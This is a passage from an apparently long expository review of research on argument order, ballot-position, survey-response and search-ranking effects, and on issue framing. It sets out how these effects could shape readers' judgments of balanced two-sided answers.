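The physicians' estimates allow a rough check of the contrast mechanism. When the history came first, it raised the estimate from 0.67 by a third of the distance to 1. When the laboratory results came first, they lowered it by 34%. If each item has the same proportional effect when it comes second, the final estimates should be 0.51 with the history first and 0.63 with the laboratory results first. The physicians' averages were 0.51 and 0.59, so the model predicts the direction of the order effect correctly but somewhat overstates its size.

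*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a more direct test. Participants showed recency when the evidence conflicted, and showed more of it when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as the product *f* × *g* implies. The recency persisted after training intended to help them with the task, so knowing how a judgment should be made may not be enough to prevent an order effect.

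The model's predictions about timing have been less accurate. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. One group judged the probability of guilt after every piece, and the other after each side's complete case. The task counts as complex in Hogarth and Einhorn's classification, so their model predicted recency in both groups. In the first group, the average final rating was 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did, and verdicts also depended on the order. The second group showed no significant order effect.

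In a second study, 93 people judged the first side piece by piece and the second side as a whole. The final ratings were 0.61 with the prosecution last and 0.55 with the defence last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recency seems to depend on people judging the *last* side piece by piece. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who see a whole case at once fit it into a coherent story, as in Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model of jury decisions. In a story, the causal links between events matter more than the order in which someone learned of them.

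These null results are weaker evidence than the positive one. With about 39 people per order in the group that judged whole cases, the 95% interval around a standardized difference is roughly ±0.44, so the study could have missed a small or even moderate effect. Qiao and Lagnado also acknowledge that their case may not have been demanding enough to make people revise their judgments as they went.

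Burns, Pothos and White (2025), in *Dwelling on the bad*, reanalysed an experiment in which 299 people read one argument for a change in behaviour and one against, then rated how likely an average American was to make the change. The first argument had more influence on the final rating when it was negative than when it was positive. When people gave no interim rating, their final ratings averaged a full point lower, on a scale from −10 to +10, than ratings given after a single argument. Each argument appeared equally often in both positions, so stronger negative arguments alone would not explain the drop. The belief-adjustment model can reproduce the asymmetry if its user sets a higher sensitivity to negative items, but Hogarth and Einhorn gave no reason to expect this. Because of the asymmetry, the two orders of a balanced answer on a proposed reform may not bias readers by equal amounts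 in opposite directions.

Burns and colleagues also report that the first argument had less influence on people's final rating when they rated that argument before reading the second. Hovland's participants, by contrast, held on to opinions they had written for publication. Recording an opinion in private may make readers feel they have finished with an argument, without committing them to defend their opinion.

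### Rival explanations

In the belief-adjustment model, the order effect comes from the contrast between a new argument and the reader's current belief. An older and simpler idea is that readers pay less attention as they go on, which would favour the first side. Both effects can occur together. In the worked example with full sensitivity, they cancel out if the reader is 62.5% as sensitive to the second argument as to the first. The reader shows recency if sensitivity to the second argument stays above that level and primacy if it falls below.

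Fading attention cannot be the whole cause of primacy. Haugtvedt and Wegener found primacy among people with reason to think hard about the messages, whose attention should fade least. Their result fits better with the explanation that the first case biases how people interpret the second. J. Edward Russo calls a version of this information distortion, in which people read new evidence as favouring whichever option is currently ahead. Suppose a reader applies Bayes' rule correctly but, having met the favourable study first, sees the opposing one as having a ratio of 1/3 instead of 1/4. The final odds are then 4/3, a belief of 57%, while the opposite order gives 43%.

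Other results are hard to explain by interpretation, which implies that people who have formed an early leaning should favour the first side more. Maegherman and colleagues predicted this for their murder case, but Stetson University's account of the experiment reports that asking for an opinion midway did not strengthen primacy. Morton (1993) compared the same two ideas in *Order effects in auditors' internal control judgments*, where perseverance in an early belief predicts primacy and contrast predicts recency. Both may occur, in which case the measured effect shows only which was stronger.

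Qiao and Lagnado's data suggest a contrast effect, in which evidence can seem stronger when it comes after the opposing case. They asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. In the group that judged step by step, ratings of guilt broadly matched what Bayes' rule gives for participants' own answers, yet order still mattered. The contrast effect is one possible reason. Another is that each calculation started from the participant's previous rating, so errors too small to stand out individually could have built up over eight steps.

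Recency can also arise when the evidence needs no interpretation. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022) showed people beads, one at a time, from a hidden box that held either mostly blue or mostly green beads. After each of eight beads, participants estimated which kind of box it was. Some sequences contained the same beads as others in reverse order, and estimates leaned toward the colour that was more common near the end.

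Ashinoff and colleagues explain this with a small change to the benchmark. At each step, the person multiplies the log-odds of their previous belief by a number below 1 before adding the new evidence. Older evidence is multiplied more times, so it counts for less. One of their simulations uses a multiplier of 0.88. With that value and new evidence at full weight, ratios of 4 and then 1/4 leave a reader at 46% instead of 50%, and the opposite order gives 54%. Unlike fading attention, this discount applies to what the person already believes, so it favours the last side.

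Quantum-probability models use the mathematics of quantum physics, without assuming that the brain works by quantum processes, because in that mathematics answering one question can change the answer to the next. A simple version represents a person's state of mind as an arrow and "yes" to each question as a line. The probability of a "yes" is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that question's line. Answering "yes" moves the arrow onto the line.

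Suppose that "voting is a duty" lies at 30° from the arrow and "voting should be compulsory" at 60° on the same side, so the two lines are 30° apart. A person who answers the duty question first says "yes" to both with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. In the reverse order, the probability is 0.25 × 0.75, or 19%. In a two-sided text, the supporters' and opponents' cases take the place of the questions. If a reader cannot adopt both points of view at once, they have to adopt one after the other, and the last one has the most influence.

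*A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* cites a study in which 291 people judged fictitious criminal cases with strong or weak arguments on each side. The quantum model fitted their judgments better than two earlier models with the same number of adjustable quantities. A good fit does not establish that people think this way. The simplest quantum models also make a risky prediction, that the chance of a second "yes" after a first is the same in either order. In the voting example it is 75%, because it depends only on the angle between the lines. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) checked predictions derived from this symmetry against existing data, and the simplest models failed in most cases. More elaborate versions are not ruled out by this test, but they are harder to refute. Burns and colleagues point out that they also do not explain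 the extra influence of negative arguments.

Each account implies a different remedy for someone who writes balanced answers. If readers' attention fades, a shorter text should help. If contrast causes the order effect, alternating the arguments should help, but shortening the text might increase recency by keeping readers alert to the end. If the first case changes how readers interpret the second, the writer should make the second case hard to misread.

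### When order should matter

The benchmark assumes that the order itself carries no information. Igou and Bless's readers seemed to treat order as a sign of importance, and Bayes' rule can show how large an order effect that inference would justify. Suppose a reader believes that a knowledgeable writer opens with the stronger side 60% of the time. Seeing the supporters first then favors the supporters by a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. An otherwise undecided reader should be 60% confident that the supporters have the better case if they come first, and 40% confident if the opponents do. The two orders therefore lead to judgments 20 points apart without any error of reasoning. If the writer chose the order by coin toss, the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay undecided, but a reader who doesn't know about the coin toss will still shift toward the side that comes first.

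Recent evidence also deserves more weight when the world is changing. Last month's poll is a better guide to an election than last year's. But this is a reason to favor evidence that arose recently, not evidence the reader came across recently. If all the arguments in an answer are equally old, it gives no reason to favor those in the second paragraph.

Ashinoff and colleagues also defend recency on the grounds that people may have only a noisy sense of what they believed a moment ago, and it is rational to rely less on an uncertain memory. This defence is weaker when people can check the evidence itself. In the experiment, the beads already drawn stayed on the screen. Someone reading a balanced answer can likewise look back at the first paragraph, so a poor memory of it is a reason to reread it before deciding. The blog post *Evidence Order Bias* similarly argues that adults should review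 their total evidence and try to correct for the order in which they learned things.

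## Position effects in ballots, survey answers and search results

The experiments described so far involved a few hundred people at most, and their answers had no consequences. Elections involve far more people making real decisions. A candidate may gain votes from their place on the ballot paper, which is a position effect. Australians call the crudest form the donkey vote, in which a person who must vote but doesn't care who wins numbers the candidates from top to bottom.

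Comparing candidates at the top of the ballot with those lower down proves little about the effect of position, because the top names may be stronger candidates. As the MIT Election Lab explains, some American states put incumbents first, and others start with the party that won the last race for governor. Alphabetical order could also mislead, since people tend to like names that share their own initials, and more surnames start with letters in the first half of the alphabet. A reliable test must compare how the same candidate does in different positions among similar voters. Laws in some places unintentionally make this possible by requiring officials to rotate the names or draw lots for their order.

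### Ohio and New York

*The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (Miller and Krosnick, 1998) used the 1992 returns from Ohio's three largest counties. Officials listed the names alphabetically in one precinct, moved the top name to the bottom for the next precinct, and so on. This rotation produced similar groups of voters, although it was not strictly random. Of 159 comparisons of turnout and registration between the groups, two showed a significant difference, fewer than the roughly eight expected by chance alone.

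Order had a statistically reliable effect in 57 of the 118 races, or 48%. Of the reliable effects, 89% were primacy effects, and on average a candidate gained 2.33 percentage points from being listed first instead of last. That average leaves out the races with no reliable effect, so it overstates the typical gain. In two-candidate races without a reliable effect, results still leaned toward the candidate listed first about three-quarters of the time, but by only 1.14 points on average. Miller and Krosnick calculated that four races could have had a different winner if every voter had seen the same order, and concluded that name order had probably done little harm to American democracy.

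Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, thought Miller and Krosnick's conclusion too optimistic because it was based only on a general election. In a primary, all the candidates belong to one party, so voters cannot use party labels to choose between them. Koppell and Steen examined the 1998 Democratic primary in New York City, where officials rotated the order of names across 5,616 small precincts. In 71 of 79 contests, the candidates listed first received more than an equal share of the votes. In the four-way race for governor, they received 27.3%, compared with an equal share of 25%.

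In seven contests, the gain from being listed first exceeded the winner's margin. One was a US House of Representatives primary that Anthony Weiner won by fewer than 500 votes out of 45,113. He beat Melinda Katz by 3,729 votes to 3,110 on ballots that listed him first, but lost to her by 3,575 to 3,282 on ballots that listed her first.

The New York and Ohio gains look similar in size but are measured on different scales. Miller and Krosnick compared a candidate's share in first place with the same candidate's share in last place, which in a two-candidate race is *D*. Koppell and Steen compared the share in first place with an equal share. Suppose candidate A gets 54% when listed first and 48% when listed second, so B gets 52% when listed first. *D* is 6 points. But if half the voters see each order, the candidate listed first gets an average of 53%, only 3 points above an equal share. The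 New York figures for two-candidate contests therefore need to be doubled to give *D*. The median gain in the local contests was 3.6 points, which in a two-candidate race would mean a *D* of about 7.

### The dispute over California

Since 1975, California officials have drawn the letters of the alphabet at random before each election and listed candidates in that order. In statewide races, this order applies to the first of 80 districts and then rotates through the rest. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) analysed 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002. The table gives the average gain in percentage points from being listed first instead of anywhere else, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

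| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic | 0.05 (−0.9 to 1.0) | 1.9 (1.3 to 2.5) |
| Republican | −0.06 (−1.1 to 1.0) | 2.2 (1.3 to 3.1) |
| Libertarian | 0.23 (0.2 to 0.3) | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.4) |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 (1.4 to 2.5) | 3.4 (1.9 to 5.0) |

The results from the primaries match those from New York. In general elections, however, Ho and Imai detected no effect of ballot position for the two major parties. Minor parties gained a few tenths of a percentage point, which matters more to them because they get so few votes.

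Earlier researchers had reported that George W. Bush gained more than 9 points in California in 2000 from being listed first instead of last. Ho and Imai showed that the districts where he was listed first happened to have more registered Republicans. The state held only one draw for ballot order, and with seven candidates each position covered only 11 or 12 districts, so such an imbalance was quite possible. By the same method, being listed first appeared to lower Al Gore's share by 4.5 points. When Ho and Imai compared the districts where Bush was listed first with all the others, his gain dropped to about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

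Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen (*How Much is Enough?*, 2005) also found little systematic effect in California's 1998 general election. But Pasek and colleagues (*Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect*, 2014) studied 402 candidates in 76 statewide California races and found a small gain from being listed first, whichever method they used. MacInnis, Miller and colleagues (*Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire*, 2021) object that Ho and Imai used data with entry errors and should have adjusted for each district's party registration.

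MacInnis and colleagues ran 84 tests of candidate order in New Hampshire elections, and 86% leaned toward primacy, an advantage for candidates listed first. They had expected the state to be a hard test because its voters get an unusual amount of campaigning and its general election ballots group candidates in party columns. In the 2016 presidential race, Donald Trump gained 1.7 points from being listed first and Hillary Clinton gained 1.5.

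Some of this research began as evidence for lawsuits. Koppell's father, a candidate for attorney general in the 1998 primary, had sued over New York's ballot rules, and two New Hampshire politicians' campaign committees paid Miller and Krosnick. Independent research would therefore be welcome, although election returns are public and others can check the results. The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds, since a gain of zero to two percentage points for major-party candidates listed first in general elections would fit most of the evidence.

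### Texas and local elections

Texas avoids the problem of a single draw because each county draws its own lots for primaries. Grant (2017), in *The Ballot Order Effect is Huge*, used data from about 225 counties and 24 primary and runoff contests in 2014. In the four-way Republican race for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, candidates gained 2.9 points from being listed first rather than last, compared with 1.1 points for being listed second and 0.5 for third. In contests for judge, the gain from being listed first reached 10 points. MacInnis and colleagues calculate an average of 5.3 points from Grant's results.

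*Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) covers the largest set of contests, 29,076 local elections in California between 1995 and 2021. These elections are nonpartisan, and a randomly ordered alphabet sets the order of names on the ballot. Candidates listed first averaged 33% of the vote and the others 22.9%, but most of that gap does not come from voters reacting to the order.

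Pooling races with different numbers of candidates can make first place look like an advantage even when position has no effect. If one race has two candidates and another has ten, and the candidates in each race split the vote equally, the two names listed first average 30%, since one gets 50% and the other 10%. The other ten names average 14%, because nine of them come from the larger race. This creates a 16-point gap without any position effect. When Freeder and colleagues compared races with the same number of candidates, the gain from being listed first was 1.3 to 1.5 points. It raised a candidate's chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 points, because a small gain in votes can decide a close race.

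### Why the estimates differ

Party labels explain much of the variation in position effects. In Ohio, the effects were 1.34 points larger in races without labels, after Miller and Krosnick controlled for press coverage and other differences. Labels are also the obvious reason California's major-party candidates gain from being listed first in primaries but not detectably in general elections.

Order effects also tend to be larger in less prominent races. In New York, being listed first gained candidates roughly 2 points in statewide primaries and almost 4 in contests for local party posts. Freeder and colleagues found larger effects for posts such as treasurer and clerk than for mayor. This may be because voters usually hear less about minor offices, an explanation that evidence from Ohio supports more directly. Miller and Krosnick counted newspaper mentions of the candidates there and estimated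 that effects were 1.56 points smaller in the most heavily covered race than in the least covered one.

In the five races that appeared on the ballot in all three counties, the average effect was 3.65 points in Franklin County, where voters had the least education, and 1.66 and 1.08 points in the other two. Three counties are too few to show that education was the reason for the difference.

Voters who know little about the candidates could favour the first name in two ways. They may stop at the first acceptable option, which psychologists call satisficing. Or they may look for reasons to support each candidate in turn, and think less about each one as they tire. Neither account explains all the evidence. If tiredness were important, order effects should grow toward the end of a long ballot, but in Ohio they shrank. *Order effects of ballot position without information-induced confirmatory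 bias* describes a mock election in which 720 people chose among six invented parties with meaningless names. The parties at the top and bottom of the list got fewer votes than those in between, so a complete lack of information doesn't guarantee an advantage for the first option.

Some of the effect may come from campaign spending rather than from voters reading the ballot. Gulzar, Robinson and Ruiz found that campaigns raise and spend more money when their candidate is at the top. If the extra spending wins votes, the measured gain includes those votes.

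### Answers in surveys

A survey question with fixed answers resembles a short ballot, except that an interviewer may read the options aloud. Miller and Krosnick's review of earlier experiments suggests that people who see a list usually favour the early options, whereas people who hear one tend to favour the last. For example, students answer written multiple-choice questions correctly more often when the right answer comes first.

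Koppell and Steen give the usual explanation, that people settle for whichever satisfactory option comes to mind most easily. Someone reading "Should voting be compulsory or voluntary?" can pause at "compulsory" and think of reasons for it, but someone hearing the question over the telephone has no time to do so, and "voluntary" is freshest in their memory when they answer.

*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) provides the most extensive evidence on questions with two options. It analyses 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys, each of which reversed the order of the options for some respondents. The order effects were mostly recency effects, in which people favoured the option they heard last, and they were more common when the question was hard to understand.

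Position effects do not appear in every written survey. *Does name order still matter for candidates in a presidential primary poll* (2017) reports a web experiment that found none. Presidential candidates may be too well known for name order to affect responses, which would fit the ballot evidence.

Lund's students leaned toward the side they heard first when they listened to an instructor. If arguments behaved like survey options, people might instead favour the last side when a voice assistant reads a balanced answer aloud, and the first side only when they read it on a screen. But an instructor's presentation gives listeners time to form an opinion of the opening case, whereas a telephone interviewer moves on to the next option after a few words.

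### Search results

Search engines also present lists, but each item leads to a page that may contain a full argument. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. In most of the experiments, Americans who knew little about Australian politics chose between the two candidates for prime minister in 2010, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott.

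Participants read a short description of each candidate and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine that offered everyone the same 30 web pages, with only the ranking differing between groups. One group saw pages favouring Gillard at the top and those favouring Abbott at the bottom, a second saw the reverse, and a third saw a mixture. Afterwards, participants chose a candidate again.

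In the largest American experiment, with 2,100 people, the number who supported the candidate favoured by their ranking rose by 37.1% from its starting level. If each group had started evenly split, about 69% of the group whose ranking favoured Gillard would have supported her at the end, compared with 31% of the group whose ranking favoured Abbott, a *D* of about 37 points. Among 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 election, who had a real decision to make and other sources of information, the increase was about 11%.

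Some of the same researchers replicated the American result in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017). They found an increase of 39.0%, which disappeared when pages favouring the two candidates alternated down the list.

Even so, the effect in search results is many times larger than the usual effect on ballots, most likely because ranking determines what people read. Searchers mostly open the results near the top, so participants who saw opposite rankings read largely different pages rather than the same pages in a different order.

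In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tested whether the order of search results changes people's attitudes. They recruited people with only mild opinions on five debated topics and showed them lists of results that were balanced overall, varying how strongly the ranking favoured one side. People's attitudes changed by similar amounts whatever the ranking. In a further analysis, which is weaker evidence because it was not planned in advance, people tended to move toward the majority view among the results they examined.

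The earlier experiments used stronger rankings and an election that participants knew almost nothing about, so this null result does not refute them. It does make them a poor guide to a balanced answer of two short paragraphs, where most readers will probably see both sides. They are more relevant when an answer is long enough for people to stop partway, because someone who stops after the supporters' case for compulsory voting has read only one side.

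### From lists to arguments

Position effects on ballots are largest where voters know least. A ballot gives only names and perhaps party labels, whereas readers of a balanced answer have just seen several reasons for each side, so one might expect position effects among them to be small.

An experiment in *Moderators of Candidate Name-Order Effects in Elections* (Kim, Krosnick and Casasanto, 2015) comes closer to reading a balanced answer. People in a national internet survey read about two invented candidates' positions on the issues and then voted. The order of the candidates' names still affected their choices, and the effect was stronger when people had less information, put in less effort or felt torn between the candidates.

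MacInnis and colleagues suggest that a voter can study two candidates carefully, find that their strengths and weaknesses nearly cancel out, and then choose based on the order of the names. A successful balanced answer might leave an undecided reader in the same position. More information should reduce the order effect if it gives readers a preference, but perhaps not if it leaves them evenly divided.

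The direction of the effect is harder to generalize, and the ballot evidence doesn't establish that the first side of a balanced answer has the advantage. Written ballots mostly show primacy effects, whereas experiments with opposing arguments show both primacy and recency. A name gives a voter little to react to, so the second name can't gain much by contrast with the first. A second argument can gain from that contrast, as the belief-adjustment model predicts, and from being fresher in the reader's memory.

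Ballots also do not show how large an effect to expect on readers. An election result averages over everyone who voted, including the many who had already decided. Suppose that 90% of voters in a two-candidate race have already decided, and that 60% of the rest choose whichever name comes first. *D* among the undecided is 60 − 40 = 20 points, but in the published returns it is only 2. A larger share of the people who ask an AI system about compulsory voting may be undecided, which would make *D* larger than on a ballot. They are also given reasons for each side, which could make it smaller.

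## Framing when both sides have their say

A ballot lists every candidate in the same format, so position is almost the only thing that varies. Someone writing a balanced answer also has to choose words to describe the issue, and the two sides usually prefer different words. Most framing experiments give each person only one side's wording, so they show that wording matters but not what happens when a text contains both sides' wording.

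### The disease problem

The standard example of equivalence framing comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

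| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

The two certain options are the same programme, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths. The gambles are also the same, each saving 200 people on average. Yet the wording changed the share choosing certainty by 50 percentage points.

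Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point set by the wording, and that each additional life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. Suppose the felt value of *x* lives is *x* to the power 0.88, an exponent they estimated in later work on money. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain option looks better. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths feel like a loss of about 195 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of about 186, so the gamble looks better.

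The effect is real, but the original experiment probably overstated it. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the disease problem in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), which ran the same set of classic experiments in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people altogether. They found a standardized difference of about 0.6, compared with about 1.1 in the original. If people split evenly between the options overall, 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 29 percentage points between the two framings, far larger than the usual order effect on a ballot.

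Researchers disagree about whether the two wordings are equivalent to readers. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people take it to mean *at least* 200. That would make the certain option better than the gamble. Similarly, reading "400 people will die" as at least 400 would make the certain option worse. In his experiments, the framing effect disappeared when the text gave exact numbers. Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin (2016) also removed the ambiguity but still found a framing effect, so misreading is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

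In 1995, Anton Kühberger described the certain option completely, giving both the number saved and the number not saved, and the framing effect vanished. This is encouraging for writers of balanced answers, because they can work out the missing half of an equivalence frame by subtraction. A writer who reports that 90.7% of enrolled Australians voted can add that 9.3% did not.

### Free speech or public safety

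Emphasis framing stresses one aspect of an issue, and readers cannot deduce the others from it. Druckman (2001) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which people may judge differently depending on whether they hear about it as an issue of free speech or of public safety. Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley had tested this example in 1997 by showing students one of two television news stories about a Klan rally in Ohio, one focused on the right to speak and the other on the danger of disorder. Students who saw the free speech story were more willing to let the Klan rally, by a little more than half a point on a seven-point scale.

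The two stories covered the same event but gave different information. A viewer who sees lines of police between the Klan and its opponents learns something about the risk of violence. But Nelson and colleagues concluded that the stories worked mainly by changing how much weight students gave to values they already held, such as free speech and public order.

Druckman notes that some scholars take framing effects as evidence that citizens are incompetent. This criticism has some force in the disease problem, where people reverse their choice although nothing of substance has changed. It has less force for the rally, because a person who cares about two values has to weigh them somehow, and a reminder of one is a reason to think about it. A more serious worry is that whoever chooses which value to remind people of controls their opinion, but that depends on nobody mentioning the other value.

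### When people meet both frames

Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004) that political opponents normally answer each other's frames, so an experiment that shows each person only one frame leaves out the most important feature of a debate.

Sniderman and Theriault asked survey respondents whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a political rally. When the question mentioned the importance of free speech, 85% were in favour, compared with 45% when it mentioned the risk of violence. Other respondents got both considerations in the same question, and their answers depended more on their own political principles than did the answers of people who had heard one side. Sniderman and Theriault found a similar result for government spending on the poor, where one frame was about giving people a chance to get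 ahead and the other was about higher taxes.

So two frames together may do something more useful than leave readers' views unchanged. In an invented group of 100 people, half care most about free speech and half about public order.

| Question mentions | In favour, free speech group (of 50) | In favour, public order group (of 50) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither value | 30 | 20 | 50% |
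| Free speech | 45 | 35 | 80% |
| Public safety | 15 | 5 | 20% |
| Both | 42 | 8 | 50% |

Overall support is 50% with no frame and 50% with both, but people with different priorities disagree more after seeing both frames. Many who had answered without thinking about what was at stake now give the answer that fits their values. A researcher who looked only at the totals would miss these changes and conclude that the frames had cancelled out. If real readers behave as these people do, a balanced answer helps them even when average opinion does not change.

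A survey question is a limited test, however. It described each value in only a phrase, and respondents answered immediately. Free speech and public safety are also familiar and about equally persuasive, whereas many debates set a strong argument against a weak one.

### Strong and weak frames

Dennis Chong and James Druckman examined unequal contests between frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They first asked a separate group to rate possible frames for persuasiveness, and used the ratings to classify frames as strong or weak. They then tested combinations of these frames on adults and students in two experiments, one about an extremist group's right to hold a rally and the other about a proposal to manage urban growth by limiting where developers could build.

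| Urban growth frame | Side | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits preserve open space | For | Strong |
| Limits raise the cost of housing | Against | Strong |
| Denser neighbourhoods build a sense of community | For | Weak |
| The question is too complicated for voters to decide | Against | Weak |

Some participants received no frame, some received one frame once or twice, and others received competing frames. The competing frames could be equal or unequal in strength, and one side could appear more often than the other.

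A strong frame presented alone shifted opinion in its direction, while a weak one had little effect. Two strong frames on opposite sides largely cancelled out, leaving average opinion close to that of participants who had read neither. When a strong frame met a weak one, opinion moved toward the strong side, even when the weak frame appeared twice. Among people who knew more about politics, a weak frame set against a strong opposing one sometimes backfired, pushing opinion further away from its own side.

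Chong and Druckman explain this in three steps. A consideration can influence an opinion only if the person has it stored in memory and understands it (availability), and if it comes to mind at the time (accessibility). A person who is motivated to think about it must also find it relevant and convincing enough to use (applicability). Repetition helps with accessibility but does little for applicability, which matters more when messages compete because the conflict gives people a reason to compare them.

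Suppose, for illustration, that a strong frame moves a reader by 8 points if it comes to mind and a weak one by 1 point, and that a single mention gives either a 50% chance of coming to mind. The strong frame then moves the reader by 4 points on average and the weak one by half a point. If repeating the weak frame raises its chance to 90%, its average effect is 0.9 points, still far below the strong frame's 4. Even if the weak frame always came to mind, its effect would be only 1 point.

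The finding is only partly circular, even though a "strong" frame is by definition one that people find persuasive. The people who rated the frames were not the people whose opinions changed, and the ratings did not guarantee that repeating a weaker frame would fail to make up the difference. But Chong and Druckman acknowledge that the ratings measure persuasiveness, not merit. A frame can be strong because it appeals to fear or to a popular symbol, so readers of a balanced answer who move toward the stronger frame have not necessarily moved toward the better argument.

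### A pair of frames that do not cancel

Opposing frames can look evenly matched on the page but differ in their effect. In a survey experiment on free trade that Michael Hiscox reported in 2006, some Americans first read that trade creates jobs and lowers prices, some read that it leads to job losses and exposes American producers to unfair competition, and some read both. The negative introduction reduced support for more trade by about 17 points, while the positive one did not increase it.

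Later replications give more detail on the result with both frames. Alexander Coppock's *Online Appendix for The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* gives estimates from two samples, one from the survey company GfK and one from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each number in the table is the change in support, on the study's own scale, compared with people who read no introduction. The standard errors are 0.02 or 0.03.

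| What people read | GfK | Mechanical Turk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive frame | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Negative frame | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Both frames | −0.11 | −0.14 |
| Expert opinion | 0.08 | 0.12 |

People who read one sentence for trade and one against it were about as opposed to trade as people who read only the sentence against. If the effects of the two frames add, the first two rows predict changes of −0.15 and −0.17 when people read both. If readers average them, the predictions are −0.075 and −0.085. The GfK result falls halfway between these predictions and the Mechanical Turk result is closer to the sum, but under either assumption the text as a whole leans against trade.

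Supporters of trade did have a stronger argument available. Telling people what experts thought raised support for trade in both samples, by almost as much as the negative frame lowered it in one of them. A writer who represented the case for trade with job creation would produce a different balance from one who used the views of economists, even if both gave each side the same number of sentences. Counting arguments or words would not reveal this difference, and neither would reversing the order of the two sides, because the difference doesn't depend on order. Detecting it requires a comparison with people who have read nothing.

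When respondents answered the question again later, the effect of reading both frames had almost disappeared in the GfK sample (from −0.11 to −0.01) and had shrunk from −0.14 to −0.05 on Mechanical Turk.

### Frames received weeks apart

If a frame's effect fades, its timing should matter, as it did in Miller and Campbell's experiment with a trial transcript. Chong and Druckman tested this in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) with opposing messages about urban growth and the Patriot Act, the American anti-terrorism law of 2001. Messages supporting the act focused on fighting terrorism, and those opposing it focused on civil liberties.

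Opposing messages received together canceled each other out, as in the earlier experiments. When the messages were days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one. People who had heard both sides therefore reached different opinions depending on whether they heard them together or separately.

The exceptions were people who evaluated the first message as they received it. In the Patriot Act experiment, Chong and Druckman asked some participants to rate how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law, and others to rate how action-oriented the wording was, which required attention but no opinion. Participants who rated their support held on to their initial opinion and gave the later message less weight, while those who rated the wording followed the later message.

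Psychologists distinguish two ways of forming an opinion, online and memory-based processing. A person who processes online keeps a running judgment and can remember it after forgetting the reasons behind it. A person who relies on memory forms an opinion only when asked, from whatever comes to mind, and recent messages come to mind more easily.

Suppose that either frame immediately moves opinion by 10 points. For readers who rely on memory, 3 of those points remain after three weeks. If they read the case for a law and then, three weeks later, the case against, they end 7 points below where they started (3 − 10). In the opposite order they end 7 points above, so *D* is −14 (−7 − 7). For readers who process online, suppose that 8 points remain and that their existing opinion halves the effect of the second message to 5 points. They end 3 points (8 − 5) towards the side they read first, so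 *D* is +6. If either kind of reader gets both frames at once, the frames cancel and *D* is zero.

Someone who asks in March for the case for compulsory voting, and in April for the case against it, will probably lean toward the one they read later. This is a point in favour of balanced answers, which present both cases together.

### Negative wording that sticks

Presenting two frames together may not cancel their effects when the frames are equivalent descriptions of one fact. In *Sticky Prospects* (2014), Alison Ledgerwood and Amber Boydstun described a surgical procedure to people as having either a 70% success rate or a 30% failure rate. As expected, people who read the success rate liked the procedure better. The researchers then gave each group the other description. People who had started with the success rate became more negative after reading the failure rate, but those who had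 started with the failure rate hardly changed their minds after reading the success rate.

One explanation is that people find it harder to convert a loss into a gain than the reverse. In another test, people imagined a disease that threatened 600 lives. They took about 7 seconds to work out how many would die if 100 survived, and about 11 seconds to work out how many would survive if 100 died. The subtraction is identical, so the extra time suggests that people find it difficult to stop thinking in terms of losses.

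Boydstun, Ledgerwood and Sparks (2019) found the same asymmetry in political settings, even when party loyalties were involved. But it is not universal. Sparks and Ledgerwood (2017) compared possible losses with possible gains in five studies with 1,566 participants. Negative descriptions of a possible loss always stuck better than positive ones. For a possible gain, positive descriptions stuck better than negative ones if the situation was unfamiliar.

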